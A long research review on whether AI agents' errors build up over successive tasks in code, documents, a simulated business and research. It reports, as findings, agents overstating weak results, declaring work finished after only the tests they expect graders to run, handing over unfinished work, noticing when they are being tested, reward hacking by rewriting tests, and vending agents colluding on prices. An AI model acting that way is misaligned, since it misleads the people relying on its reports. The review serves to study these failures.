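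In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied code that passes its tests. Their method, CodeThread, starts from a task in a benchmark such as SWE-bench. They delete the contents of the functions involved, leaving only each function's name and inputs, and ask an agent to rewrite them from a detailed description. They keep the agent's version only if it passes all the project's existing tests and does not already solve the benchmark task. The same model then attempts that task twice, once on the agent's version and once on the human original.

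The experiment covered four models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, on four benchmarks. The model did worse on the agent's code in 12 of the 16 combinations, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks tend to involve more files. Some of the other results involve too few tasks to mean much. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on FeatBench, for example, comes from two tasks out of 16. When the results for all models and benchmarks are pooled, the success rate is about 53% on human code and 48% on agent code. This 5-point gap is close to the 5.6-point gap in SWE-Maintain, even though none of the starting code in CodeThread fails an existing test.

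### What the regression shows

To find the cause, Patel and colleagues examined the cases in which a model succeeded on only one of the two versions. In 65% of the 405 cases with complete data, the model succeeded only on the human code. They used logistic regression to estimate how each of 12 features of a case changed the odds that the success was on the human code. These features included the complexity and length of the code, how much the two later edits overlapped, and how often the other models solved the same task.

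The only feature of the inherited code that stood out was whether the agent had changed how a function handles unexpected input or errors. The researchers had a language model label three kinds of change: refusing input that the original accepted, quietly substituting a default for missing data, and raising a different error. In the shop, for example, the original function might stop with an error if an order has no currency, while the agent's version assumes dollars. Both versions would pass the existing tests unless a test covered such an order.

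A change of this sort multiplied the odds by 1.83 (interval 1.15 to 2.92). If cases without such a change split 60 to 40 in favour of the human code, cases with one would split about 73 to 27. The odds were also higher when the task was easier and when the later edit added more lines to the agent's code than to the human code, though the longer edit may result from difficulty rather than cause it.

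The four measures of the inherited code's complexity or length had no clear effect. Their odds ratios were all between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no effect, but the intervals were wide. The interval for cyclomatic complexity, the branch count that structural erosion also uses, ran from 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

The regression is only weak evidence about causes. It explains little of the variation between cases, with a pseudo-R² of 0.069 on a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction. If none of the 12 features tested mattered, and they were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The result for error handling held when the researchers used a second model to label the cases, but they were the same 405 cases.

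A model also checked 262 failures in which the agent's functions differed from the originals in more than style. It traced the failing test to that difference in 54 of them (21%), leaving most of the failures unexplained.

### Could both studies be right?

Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage in agent code that passes its tests, but Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage of about 5 points. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

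| | Pan and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wrote first | A fix, feature or other small change | Existing functions, from a detailed description |
| What its code had to pass | The hidden tests of all earlier changes | The project's existing tests |
| Later change | 61% touch a file that an earlier change also touched | Builds directly on the rewritten functions |
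| Models | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 |
| Difference on agent code that passes | +2.7 points with all tests, −1.1 on the new request | About −5 points |

The results may be closer than they seem. Pan and colleagues say that their data exclude a disadvantage of more than half a point, but this applies only to the stricter measure, which includes all the earlier tests. For the new request alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. Many of their later changes also had little to do with the agent's earlier code. If agents lost 5 points only when they had to rework agent code, and this applied to the 61% of changes that share a file with an earlier one, the average loss would be about 3 points, which is inside that interval.

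Each study also leaves out some cases. In SWE-Maintain, the code that passes all earlier tests comes from the easier series. Agents starting from the developers' code fully succeeded on 54% of those changes and 24% of the others. If awkward code matters most in hard tasks, the experiment would tend to miss its effect. CodeThread is biased in the other direction because it discards any rewritten function that already solves the later task, which removes some of the agents' best work. On SWE-bench Verified, its results cover only 186 to 233 of the 441 suitable tasks, depending on the model.

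Models may also have memorised the human code or fix from their training data, which would favour the human version in both experiments. Pan and colleagues point out that this advantage should have appeared among their passing cases, where they found none. But their projects are small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and models may have memorised less of them than of the well-known projects in SWE-bench.

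Both studies may be detecting broken behaviour. Code can pass every existing test and still handle errors incorrectly. Patel and colleagues treat this as a maintainability problem, but a function that assumes dollars when the currency is missing is wrong if the rest of the program expects an error, even if its design is clear. If both studies are detecting such faults, some of the loss in CodeThread comes from inherited faults that the tests missed, and neither study shows that tangled code makes later changes fail. However, the 21% figure suggests that inherited faults can't explain all of the loss.

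### Does cleaner code help?

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested the effect of tangled code directly by comparing clean and messy versions of six codebases, with the same behaviour in both versions. Agents made three clean codebases messier, for instance by duplicating logic and merging small functions into large ones, and cleaned up three messier ones. Both versions had to pass the same tests, sometimes slightly adjusted for the reorganised code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then did each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs.

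The agent did about as well on cleaner code as on messier code. On average, its solutions passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones. On the cleaner code, it read 7% fewer tokens and wrote 8.5% fewer. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, which may reflect less uncertainty about its edits.

Most of the reduction in tokens came from tasks that spanned several parts of a program, where the agent read 11% fewer tokens on the cleaner version. On tasks centred on one very complex piece of code, it read about 2% more. Splitting a huge function into well-named helpers sometimes let the agent search directly for the right place. In one such task, on a function that chose between hundreds of instructions, it read 35% fewer tokens. In another task, the clean-up had added helper functions around the main logic without simplifying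 it, and the agent read 8% more. The agent used fewer tokens on the cleaner version in 16 of the 27 tasks where the researchers expected a difference. Token use also varied a lot between identical runs of the same task, and the highest run typically used two and a half times as many tokens as the lowest.

Both researchers work for SonarSource, which owns three of the codebases and makes SonarQube, the tool they used to measure cleanliness. The token savings suit the company's commercial interest, but the finding that cleaner code did not improve the results is more credible because it goes against that interest.

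The experiment suggests that structural erosion makes an agent's next task more expensive, but it doesn't settle whether erosion makes the task more likely to fail. More than 90% of the tests passed on both versions, so cleaner code had little room to help. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent had broken other parts of the program, where duplicated logic would be most likely to do harm. And each run was a single task, so any effect that builds up over many changes would not appear.

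A much larger comparison also gives little sign that agents' code is unusually hard to maintain. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows 37,623 pull requests by five commercial coding agents and comparable human contributors, including 90 days of maintenance after merging. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than the human code. The study is observational, though, so people may have given the agents easier work or rejected their worst code before merging it.

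### What happens to requirements from earlier conversations?

The experiments so far concern what an agent inherits in the files. But a client may have stated a requirement months ago that no test or comment reflects. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReqMemBench, a benchmark built from the message histories of 44 real projects that produced software, documents and circuit boards. An agent takes over partway through a project. It gets the earlier messages, the client's new request and the project's files, and has 30 minutes to make the change.

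Automatic tests exist for 37 of these takeovers, from seven projects. They check that the project still builds, that the new request is fulfilled, and that selected earlier requirements still hold. A complete delivery has to pass all three checks. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made 222 attempts in total, and only 11 (4.95%) were complete deliveries.

They then tried to remove the difficulty of finding the requirements. The agents made 6 complete deliveries when given only the messages relevant to the request, and 18 when given a correct list of the relevant requirements in place of the messages and the request.

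| Check | All earlier messages | Relevant messages only | Correct list of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project builds | 58.6% | 47.3% | 96.4% |
| Earlier requirements hold | 51.4% | 40.5% | 91.0% |
| New request done | 6.3% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| All three | 4.95% | 2.70% | 8.11% |

With the correct list, agents scored much higher on preserving earlier requirements but hardly any higher on the new request. The starting projects already passed the first two checks, so an agent that submitted the project unchanged would have scored 100% on both. Claude Sonnet 5 did score 100% on both with the correct list, while completing none of the new requests. A run that ended without a submission failed every check. The rise from 51% to 91% could therefore have come partly from more runs finishing, or from agents doing less damage because they changed less.

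The very low scores on new requests are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the untouched projects failed these tests, but they don't report a reference solution that passes them, so some of the tests may be unreasonably strict. The correct list also replaced the client's own words, which might have contained useful details. For these reasons, the increase from 4.95% to 8.11% isn't a good estimate of how many failures come from lost requirements.

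A separate exercise shows more directly that agents lose track of requirements. For 349 takeovers, including some without automatic tests, agents had to write out the requirements before and after the new request. In the 312 takeovers where the request was clear enough to act on, no model ever gave a fully correct account of the updated requirements. A single wrong detail makes an answer incorrect, and the reference answers depend partly on language models' judgement. But even on a measure that gives partial credit, the best model, Opus 5.5, scored only 0.17 out of 1.

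In one project, the client asked for a battery connector to be moved to the back of a circuit board, opposite the USB port. Opus 5.5 correctly listed the board's existing layout requirements, including eight mounting holes of a particular size. In the same answer, it left all of these out of its list of requirements after the move, although the client had not withdrawn any of them. The board it then produced passed the check on earlier requirements but failed because the connector was in the wrong place. A model can therefore leave a requirement out of a summary and still meet it, perhaps because the existing files preserve it.

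GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same change with the correct list of requirements. It updated the design summary to put the connector on the back of the board but submitted the circuit-board file unchanged. The agent had written the requirement down correctly but, like the first agents in SWE-Residual, submitted unfinished work. Whoever took over the project next would have found a summary that didn't match the circuit-board file.

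## Do errors also build up in documents, business operations and research?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from software, where tests catch at least some mistakes. A contract, a set of accounts or a research paper usually has no test suite, so an agent's error can stay there until a person notices it. Experiments clearly show that errors build up in documents. In a simulated business, early agents often failed after a simple misunderstanding, while recent results suggest that newer ones can stay profitable for a year. Research agents make mistakes that could easily spread from one project to the next, but the main studies look at one project at a time, so they can't show whether this happens.

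### Measuring damage by undoing each edit

Most requests to edit a document have many good answers, which makes the results hard to score automatically. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing each edit with its reversal. One of its test documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model first splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so researchers can score it without deciding what the separate files should look like.

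The model makes each edit in a new session, where it sees the current files but not the original or any earlier conversation. Ten of these round trips make 20 successive edits, each starting from the previous edit's output.

The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields. The documents include recipes, subtitles, crystal structures, weaving patterns, sheet music and Python code. Each main document is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long and comes with other files on the same topic that the model doesn't need.

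For each field, the researchers wrote a program that extracts a document's contents and compares them with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, while changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. Simpler methods missed much of the damage. When GPT 5.4 compared the documents instead, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in scores among the harder cases. Language models also tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked like the originals. A second AI asked to read over an edited document may therefore miss serious errors.

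All 19 models the researchers tested lost content. The table shows the average score out of 100 for six of them, and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
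| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The study's three best models lost 25 points on average. The score is weighted, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. A short test would have missed some differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

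Python was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models managed this for Python. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed it in only 11 of the 52 fields. A likely reason for Python's advantage is that developers train models heavily on tasks where a program can check the answer, as it often can with code. Running tests during the experiment can't explain it, because the models had no tools. The Python result is consistent with the regressions that agents cause in software benchmarks, because rearranging a short file and putting it back is much easier than adding features to a large project.

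### A few large errors

In individual runs, Laban and colleagues found that a document would come through several round trips almost intact and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large losses account for about 80% of all the damage. Averaged across runs, they look like constant small errors, because the average falls by a few points per round trip. Better models made the large losses later and in fewer runs, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

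The figures for GPT 5.4 imply that runs with at least one large loss lost roughly 40 points to such losses, while the other 45% of runs lost little. Someone who delegates 20 edits to it would therefore usually get back a document that is either nearly perfect or badly wrong, and seldom one with 28% damage. Checking the first few results would also be falsely reassuring, because only 14% of GPT 5.4's runs had a large loss in the first round trip.

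Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while the best models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it. A changed quantity in a recipe is easier to overlook than the loss of half its steps. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting, merging or classifying its contents, did more harm than local edits.

### Do errors in documents make further errors more likely?

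The damage accumulates but doesn't accelerate, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of its score in the first round trip. If it had kept the same share in all ten, it would have ended on 56 rather than 71.5. Its score fell by only 0.6 points in the tenth.

One likely reason the decline slows is that most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the model had to repeat some of them. Repeating an edit that has already garbled a table can do little further damage. Consistent with this, a varied series of edits did more damage than the same edit repeated throughout. The average also combines documents that lose most of their content early with others that hold up better. As with METR's mix of easy and hard tasks, the decline can therefore slow even if no document has become safer to edit.

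The damage slowed but didn't stop. When the researchers extended the series to 100 edits for four models, GPT 5.4's score dropped below 60, and none of the four showed signs of levelling off. The model can repair very little here, so repairs don't balance the new damage. If it finds 800 grams of butter in a recipe, it might suspect a mistake, but it can't know that the original figure was 200.

Longer documents degraded more. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Laban and colleagues interpret this as length and number of edits multiplying each other's effects, but simple accumulation would be enough to explain it. If the extra length had lowered the score by another 0.7 points in each of the ten round trips that make up 20 edits, the total drop would have been 7 points, more than the 3.6 observed.

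There is more direct evidence that an early error can cause a later one. The researchers had GPT 5.4 judge, for a sample of edits, whether the model had really tried to carry out the request. Among edits from round trips that scored below 20, it classed about 8% as impossible because earlier errors had removed the content that the request referred to. These round trips were the worst cases, and such errors explain only a small part of them.

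### How well does the test match real editing?

Few people ask for an edit and then ask to have it undone. The reversal could exaggerate the damage, because a model might make the edit correctly and err only when undoing it. It could also hide damage, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse, and models only partly completed about one edit in six. A model that returned every document unchanged would get a perfect score, although the sample suggests that models attempted at least part of the request 94% of the time.

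A more serious objection is that the models had to write out each file in full, whereas an agent can change just one line. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing them and running code. All four did worse with the tools, ending 6 points lower on average, and GPT 5.4 ended 3 points lower. The models still wrote files out themselves more often than they used code to edit them. But the harness was basic, and the better models used code more, so a modern agent in a good harness might do considerably better.

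Microsoft, where all three researchers work, later made a similar point in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking and a poor guide to products that have verification steps and specialised tools. The notes give no figures for how much those safeguards help. Danjou, in *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, argues that people should keep delegating but apply the automatic checks that programmers already use on each other's code. This is easier for some documents than others, because a program can confirm that a ledger's total hasn't changed but can't easily tell whether a contract still means the same thing.

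The models also date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have come out since. Scores had been rising fast, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. The best models now therefore probably lose less than the 25 points reported, although nothing in the study suggests that the problem would disappear with the next release.

### Running a vending machine for a year

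A business has no original version to restore, but its bank balance gives a measure of how well it is doing. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Each task is easy, but *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reported that every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot their orders, and they rarely recovered.

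In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought that an order had arrived when it hadn't, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. When the two-dollar daily fee kept coming out of its account, it concluded that somebody was stealing the money and tried to report it to the FBI. Checking the stock would have cleared up the first mistake, but the agent based each decision on the false belief behind the previous one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had the highest average result of any model, so the same agent could run the business well in one run and fail completely in another.

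Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when a run failed and when the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once, filled up. A correlation would have been plausible, because the harness drops the oldest messages when the window is full, and the agent could then forget an order that it has already placed.

The second version of the test gives another reason to doubt that explanation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it as a simulated year with five runs per model and additions such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens per run, enough to fill its 69,000-token context window more than 800 times. If a full window were enough to make an agent collapse, no agent would make a profit over the year. Forgetting could still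 cost agents money, though they can keep notes and set reminders to forget less.

Newer models do make a profit. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a year. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, which suggests that it usually kept the business going, although the average could include a failed run. The agents could email each other, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

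Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year in the version without competitors. It thought the models of the time fell short mainly because they lacked analytical skills, since they were already getting better at staying coherent. Profit is therefore a poor measure of compounding. An agent that prices a drink too low loses money on every sale, and the total loss grows all year even if the mistake causes no others.

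### Research that builds on its first attempt

A research project can go wrong because of one bad early decision, such as testing an idea on unsuitable data. The researcher then has to notice the problem and be willing to start again. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of whether agents do this. The researchers gave each agent the central question of one of two unpublished papers and six days to investigate it. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

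R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after testing them on low-quality or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They had the resources to try again, since neither spent even half of its $3,000 budget for model use and one finished seven hours early.

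The agents also used AI tools to review their own drafts, and these reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. One paper went through ten rounds of revision, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. When several review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

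This is some of the best evidence that an agent's early choices can limit the rest of a research project, but it comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches to the same questions. The researchers also didn't restart an agent from a better first decision, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the early choices and how much from a general lack of research ability.

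The research group Epoch AI has found similar habits in newer models by testing them on its own work. The October round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

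In the research tasks, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could make them rely even more on their first attempts, because an agent that rates its own draft as the best version has little reason to revise it.

In another Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the published method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of that method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better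 without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the published method.

Neither Epoch study isolates compounding, because no task started from the finished work of an earlier one. The studies do show that agents stick with first attempts and report weak results as strong ones, and both habits would let errors build up over a series of projects. To measure that buildup, researchers would need to give the next agent either the overstated report or a corrected one and compare the results, much as Pan and colleagues did with code.

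### Where are errors hardest to repair?

An error is more likely to be repaired if it shows up early, if someone can undo it, and if there is a correct version to compare it with.

| Kind of work | When does an error show? | Can someone undo it? | Is there a correct version to compare with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | At once if a test covers it, otherwise when a user or a later change runs into it | Usually, except for lost data and effects on users | Tests cover part of the intended behaviour |
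| Documents | When somebody reads or uses the damaged part | Yes, if somebody kept an earlier version | The earlier version, for everything the edit should have left alone |
| Business operations | Within days if sales stop, but perhaps never if a price is slightly wrong | Often not, because the money or time has gone | No, only the results of other strategies |
| Research | When somebody repeats the work or builds on it | The paper can be corrected, but later work may already depend on it | Rarely, unless people have already answered the question |

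Document errors should be among the easiest to repair. Comparing the new version with the previous one would show that 200 grams had become 800, and restoring the old figure would take seconds. The models in DELEGATE-52 couldn't do this because they never saw an earlier version, so the damage in that experiment shows what can happen when nobody compares versions. Large reorganisations did the most harm, and they are hard to check even with a comparison because almost every line has moved.

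In a business, serious errors are easier to notice but harder to reverse. An empty vending machine earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to investigate within days. This may have helped newer agents recover from mistakes that ruined the early runs. But if an agent charges the wrong price for a year, it cannot recover the lost income.

Errors in research can be hard to detect, slow to surface and difficult to trace. Suppose an agent reports that a training method works well when it has achieved only 15% of the intended improvement. The report contains no code that could fail and expose the error, so a second agent could spend days refining the method before getting disappointing results. It would then have to decide whether the original finding or its own experiment was wrong. If it blamed its own experiment, a third project could still build on the overstated result.

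## Does rewarding one task at a time teach agents to ignore later costs?

Agents that stick with their first attempt, or build on faulty code without fixing it, may have learned to do so in training. Developers improve coding models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In nearly all published methods, the score covers one finished task and the trainers then discard the code, so any problems the code would cause in later changes don't affect what the model learns.

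This describes the reward accurately, but it's less clear that the reward explains how agents behave. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains one copy of a model on separate tasks and another on series of changes to code it wrote itself, then compares the two.

### What the reward leaves out

Suppose an agent makes n changes to a codebase, and rₖ is the reward for change k, such as 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. Let τ₁ be the agent's whole attempt at the first change, including every file it reads and every command it runs, and let p(τ₁) be the probability that the model makes that attempt. Single-task training tries to maximise the expected value of r₁, so it adjusts the model in the direction

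E[r₁ × ∇ ln p(τ₁)].

The second factor is the adjustment that makes the attempt more likely, and r₁ determines how strongly to apply it. Training on the whole series would instead maximise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. The part of the adjustment that concerns the first change would then be

E[(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) × ∇ ln p(τ₁)].

Training could now reinforce a first change because it made the second and third easier. Training on all n changes separately does not do this, because each attempt at the second change starts from the developers' code, regardless of what the agent did in the first. So r₂ contains no information about τ₁.

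People sometimes call this "single-step" training, but the step is a whole task that may contain hundreds of actions. The final reward applies to all of them, so a model can learn to use ten commands to read the code because this helps a hundred commands later. The reward doesn't encourage planning beyond the end of the task.

Rewarding one task at a time also doesn't directly discourage good design. Trainers usually compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so if a tidy solution and a messy one both pass, the model keeps whatever preference it already had. Training discourages the better design when it takes longer or is more likely to fail on the current task.

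### Patch or redesign?

In the invented shop, the agent could add a quick rule at the checkout or redesign the program to store a currency with every amount. Suppose the quick rule has a 0.95 chance of passing its tests, but each of five later changes then has only a 0.70 chance of passing. The redesign has a 0.85 chance because it touches more files, but each later change then has a 0.90 chance.

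| | First change | Each of five later changes | Expected passes out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 0.95 | 0.70 | 4.45 |
| Redesign | 0.85 | 0.90 | 5.35 |

Rewarding one task at a time favours the patch, while rewarding the whole series favours the redesign. Even with only one later change, the redesign is slightly ahead, at 1.75 to 1.65. With these numbers, the patch would be the better choice only if the owner were less than 10% likely to ever ask for each of the five later changes.

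Single-task reward also discourages the agent from replacing an earlier patch with a redesign. Suppose it chose the patch but could still do the redesign as part of the second change, which would lower that change's chance of passing from 0.70 to 0.60. The expected number of passes across all six changes would be 0.95 + 0.60 + 4 × 0.90 = 5.15, compared with 4.45 if it never redesigned. But an agent rewarded only for the second change does better by adding another patch, because the patch is more likely to pass.

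These results depend on the 20-point gap between 0.70 and 0.90, which is larger than the average gaps that researchers have measured between agents' working code and developers' code. With five later changes, the redesign is the better choice if the gap is more than 2 points. Patel and colleagues found a gap of about 5 points, which would be enough. Pan and colleagues found a gap of only about 1 point for working code, so the redesign would need more than ten later changes to be the better choice. In the experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt, the agent passed slightly more tests on the messier code. None of these studies compared a patch with a redesign of the same feature, so the gap could be much larger in a case like the shop's. But they suggest that foresight often helps less than in this example, at least over a few changes.

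### Regret and regret-sensitivity

In the theory of sequential decisions, regret is the difference between the total reward a decision-maker could have had and the total it got. If aₜ is the choice it made in round t, and rₜ(a) is the reward that choice a would have given in that round, its regret after T rounds is

max over a of Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ).

This textbook version assumes that a choice doesn't affect later rewards, as when a gambler chooses between slot machines with fixed odds, but in a codebase it does. Another version, policy regret, accounts for this by comparing the whole series with how it would have gone under a different way of choosing. In the shop, the patch's expected policy regret is 5.35 − 4.45 = 0.90 changes. If only the first change is counted, the patch has no regret, because it was the option most likely to pass. An agent can therefore make the best choice for each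 task on its own and still build up regret over the series.

Rewarding one task at a time may fail to teach agents regret-sensitivity, here meaning the tendency to weigh the later consequences of a choice and to revise earlier choices that prove bad. An agent doesn't need to feel anything to do either. The term is not established in AI research. The nearest published phrase may be "write-time regret", in the title of *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026), which draws on research into agents' memory.

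### How developers reward coding models

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes SWE-RL, an early project from 2025 that applied reinforcement learning to real software changes. SWE-RL scored each patch by its similarity to the one the developers had written, rather than by whether it passed tests. This may have accidentally taught models some of the developers' foresight. If the shop's developers had stored a currency with every order, a model would have scored higher for doing the same, even if no test required it. But it would also have scored badly for an equally good design that looked different.

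Most later projects run tests instead, much as SWE-bench does. In *Li²SAO* (2026), for example, the scoring program applies the model's patch to a fresh copy of the original code. The reward is 1 if all the new tests and all the old ones pass, and 0 otherwise.

Single-task rewards like this one do penalise immediate regressions. *Maco-RL* (2026) includes tasks where the agent implements a product requirements document across several files, and the reward depends on both adding the new features and preserving existing behaviour. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use a stricter rule. The reward is the share of new checks that pass, but it drops to zero if any old test breaks. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 new checks scores 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 old tests scores 0. Under this rule, the agent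 in the shop example would have scored 0 for the change that broke the refund test, but it would have received full marks for the tax change, even though that change left the address rule in three places.

Some developers reward more than passing tests. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a core score that requires all new and old tests to pass, with penalties for faulty tool calls and partial credit for useful work in failed attempts. A second model judges how the agent diagnosed the problem and checked its fix. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the reward is based on correctness, succinctness and "conformance to software engineering principles", with extra rewards for coding style. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor again rewarded brevity and elegance when training the next version, Composer 2.5.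 Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* describes one type of task in its training, in which the model must rebuild a feature removed from a working codebase and tests decide the reward.

Developers probably train on single tasks partly because longer series take more computation. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, each reward for a coding agent required starting an isolated environment, making tens to hundreds of tool calls, and then running a test suite. The developers used only about 4,000 tasks for this stage. A series of six changes would need roughly six times as much work before the model received its full reward.

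These disclosures come mostly from smaller or more open developers. The companies behind the leading models publish much less about their rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies already train agents on series of changes.

### Do models neglect what the reward doesn't measure?

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu gives a first-hand account of training and evaluating large coding agents. The agent would guess in its private reasoning which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy tests, and declare the task done as soon as they passed, without covering unusual cases or meeting the real requirement. In office work, agents similarly handed over barely acceptable work after very few steps when they could have done considerably better.

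Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score, such as by rewriting a test so that it always passes. These agents found no loophole and did only as much work as they thought the grader would check. Forcing them to continue after they said they were finished helped a lot, and so did giving them better examples of finished work to imitate. Fu's impression is that the problem gets worse in larger and more capable models, but the cause is unclear.

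One possible cause is that models learn to notice when someone is testing them. Fu cites an OpenAI study of a training run that aimed only at capability. During that run, the share of responses mentioning a possible test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests. But it stayed at zero on capability tests, which are closer to ordinary coding tasks, so the study only weakly supports this explanation.

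Fu's agents cut corners on the present task, which isn't the same as ignoring the effects on later changes. But the next change starts from whatever the agent left unfinished. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, test failures left by earlier changes explained most of the disadvantage of building on agents' code.

A controlled experiment on a different kind of omission gives firmer evidence. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained copies of the same model to solve competitive programming problems, but rewarded each copy on a different set of tests. The loosest reward counted only tests with inputs shorter than 100, others allowed inputs up to 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and the strictest counted every test. A slow program can pass a test with a small input but run out of time on one with a large input.

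Models trained with looser rewards wrote more programs that exceeded time or memory limits. Those trained with stricter rewards exceeded the limits less often but gave more wrong answers, so they solved about the same share of hard problems. The pattern held for models that only reasoned, models that could run Python, and agents working in a terminal.

Large inputs are a reasonable stand-in for later changes, because a reward based on small tests doesn't measure either. The experiment suggests that leaving something out of the reward changes behaviour, and that adding it back may worsen results elsewhere. However, running fast enough was part of the original task, whereas an agent usually has to guess what the next request will be.

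A test-based reward could also explain the changes in error handling that Patel and colleagues linked to later failures. A function that silently fills in a missing value is less likely to crash during a test than one that stops with an error. If the model gets no reward when the code crashes and no penalty for adding an unnecessary default value, training will tend to favour adding the default. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

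### Can a reward measure good design?

If the problem is that the reward ignores design, the simplest remedy is to add a score for it. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a program that looks for faults such as excessive complexity, unused code and security risks. Each fault has a weight from 0.5 for a minor note to 10 for a critical problem. If W is the sum of the weights, then

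quality = 1/(1 + W).

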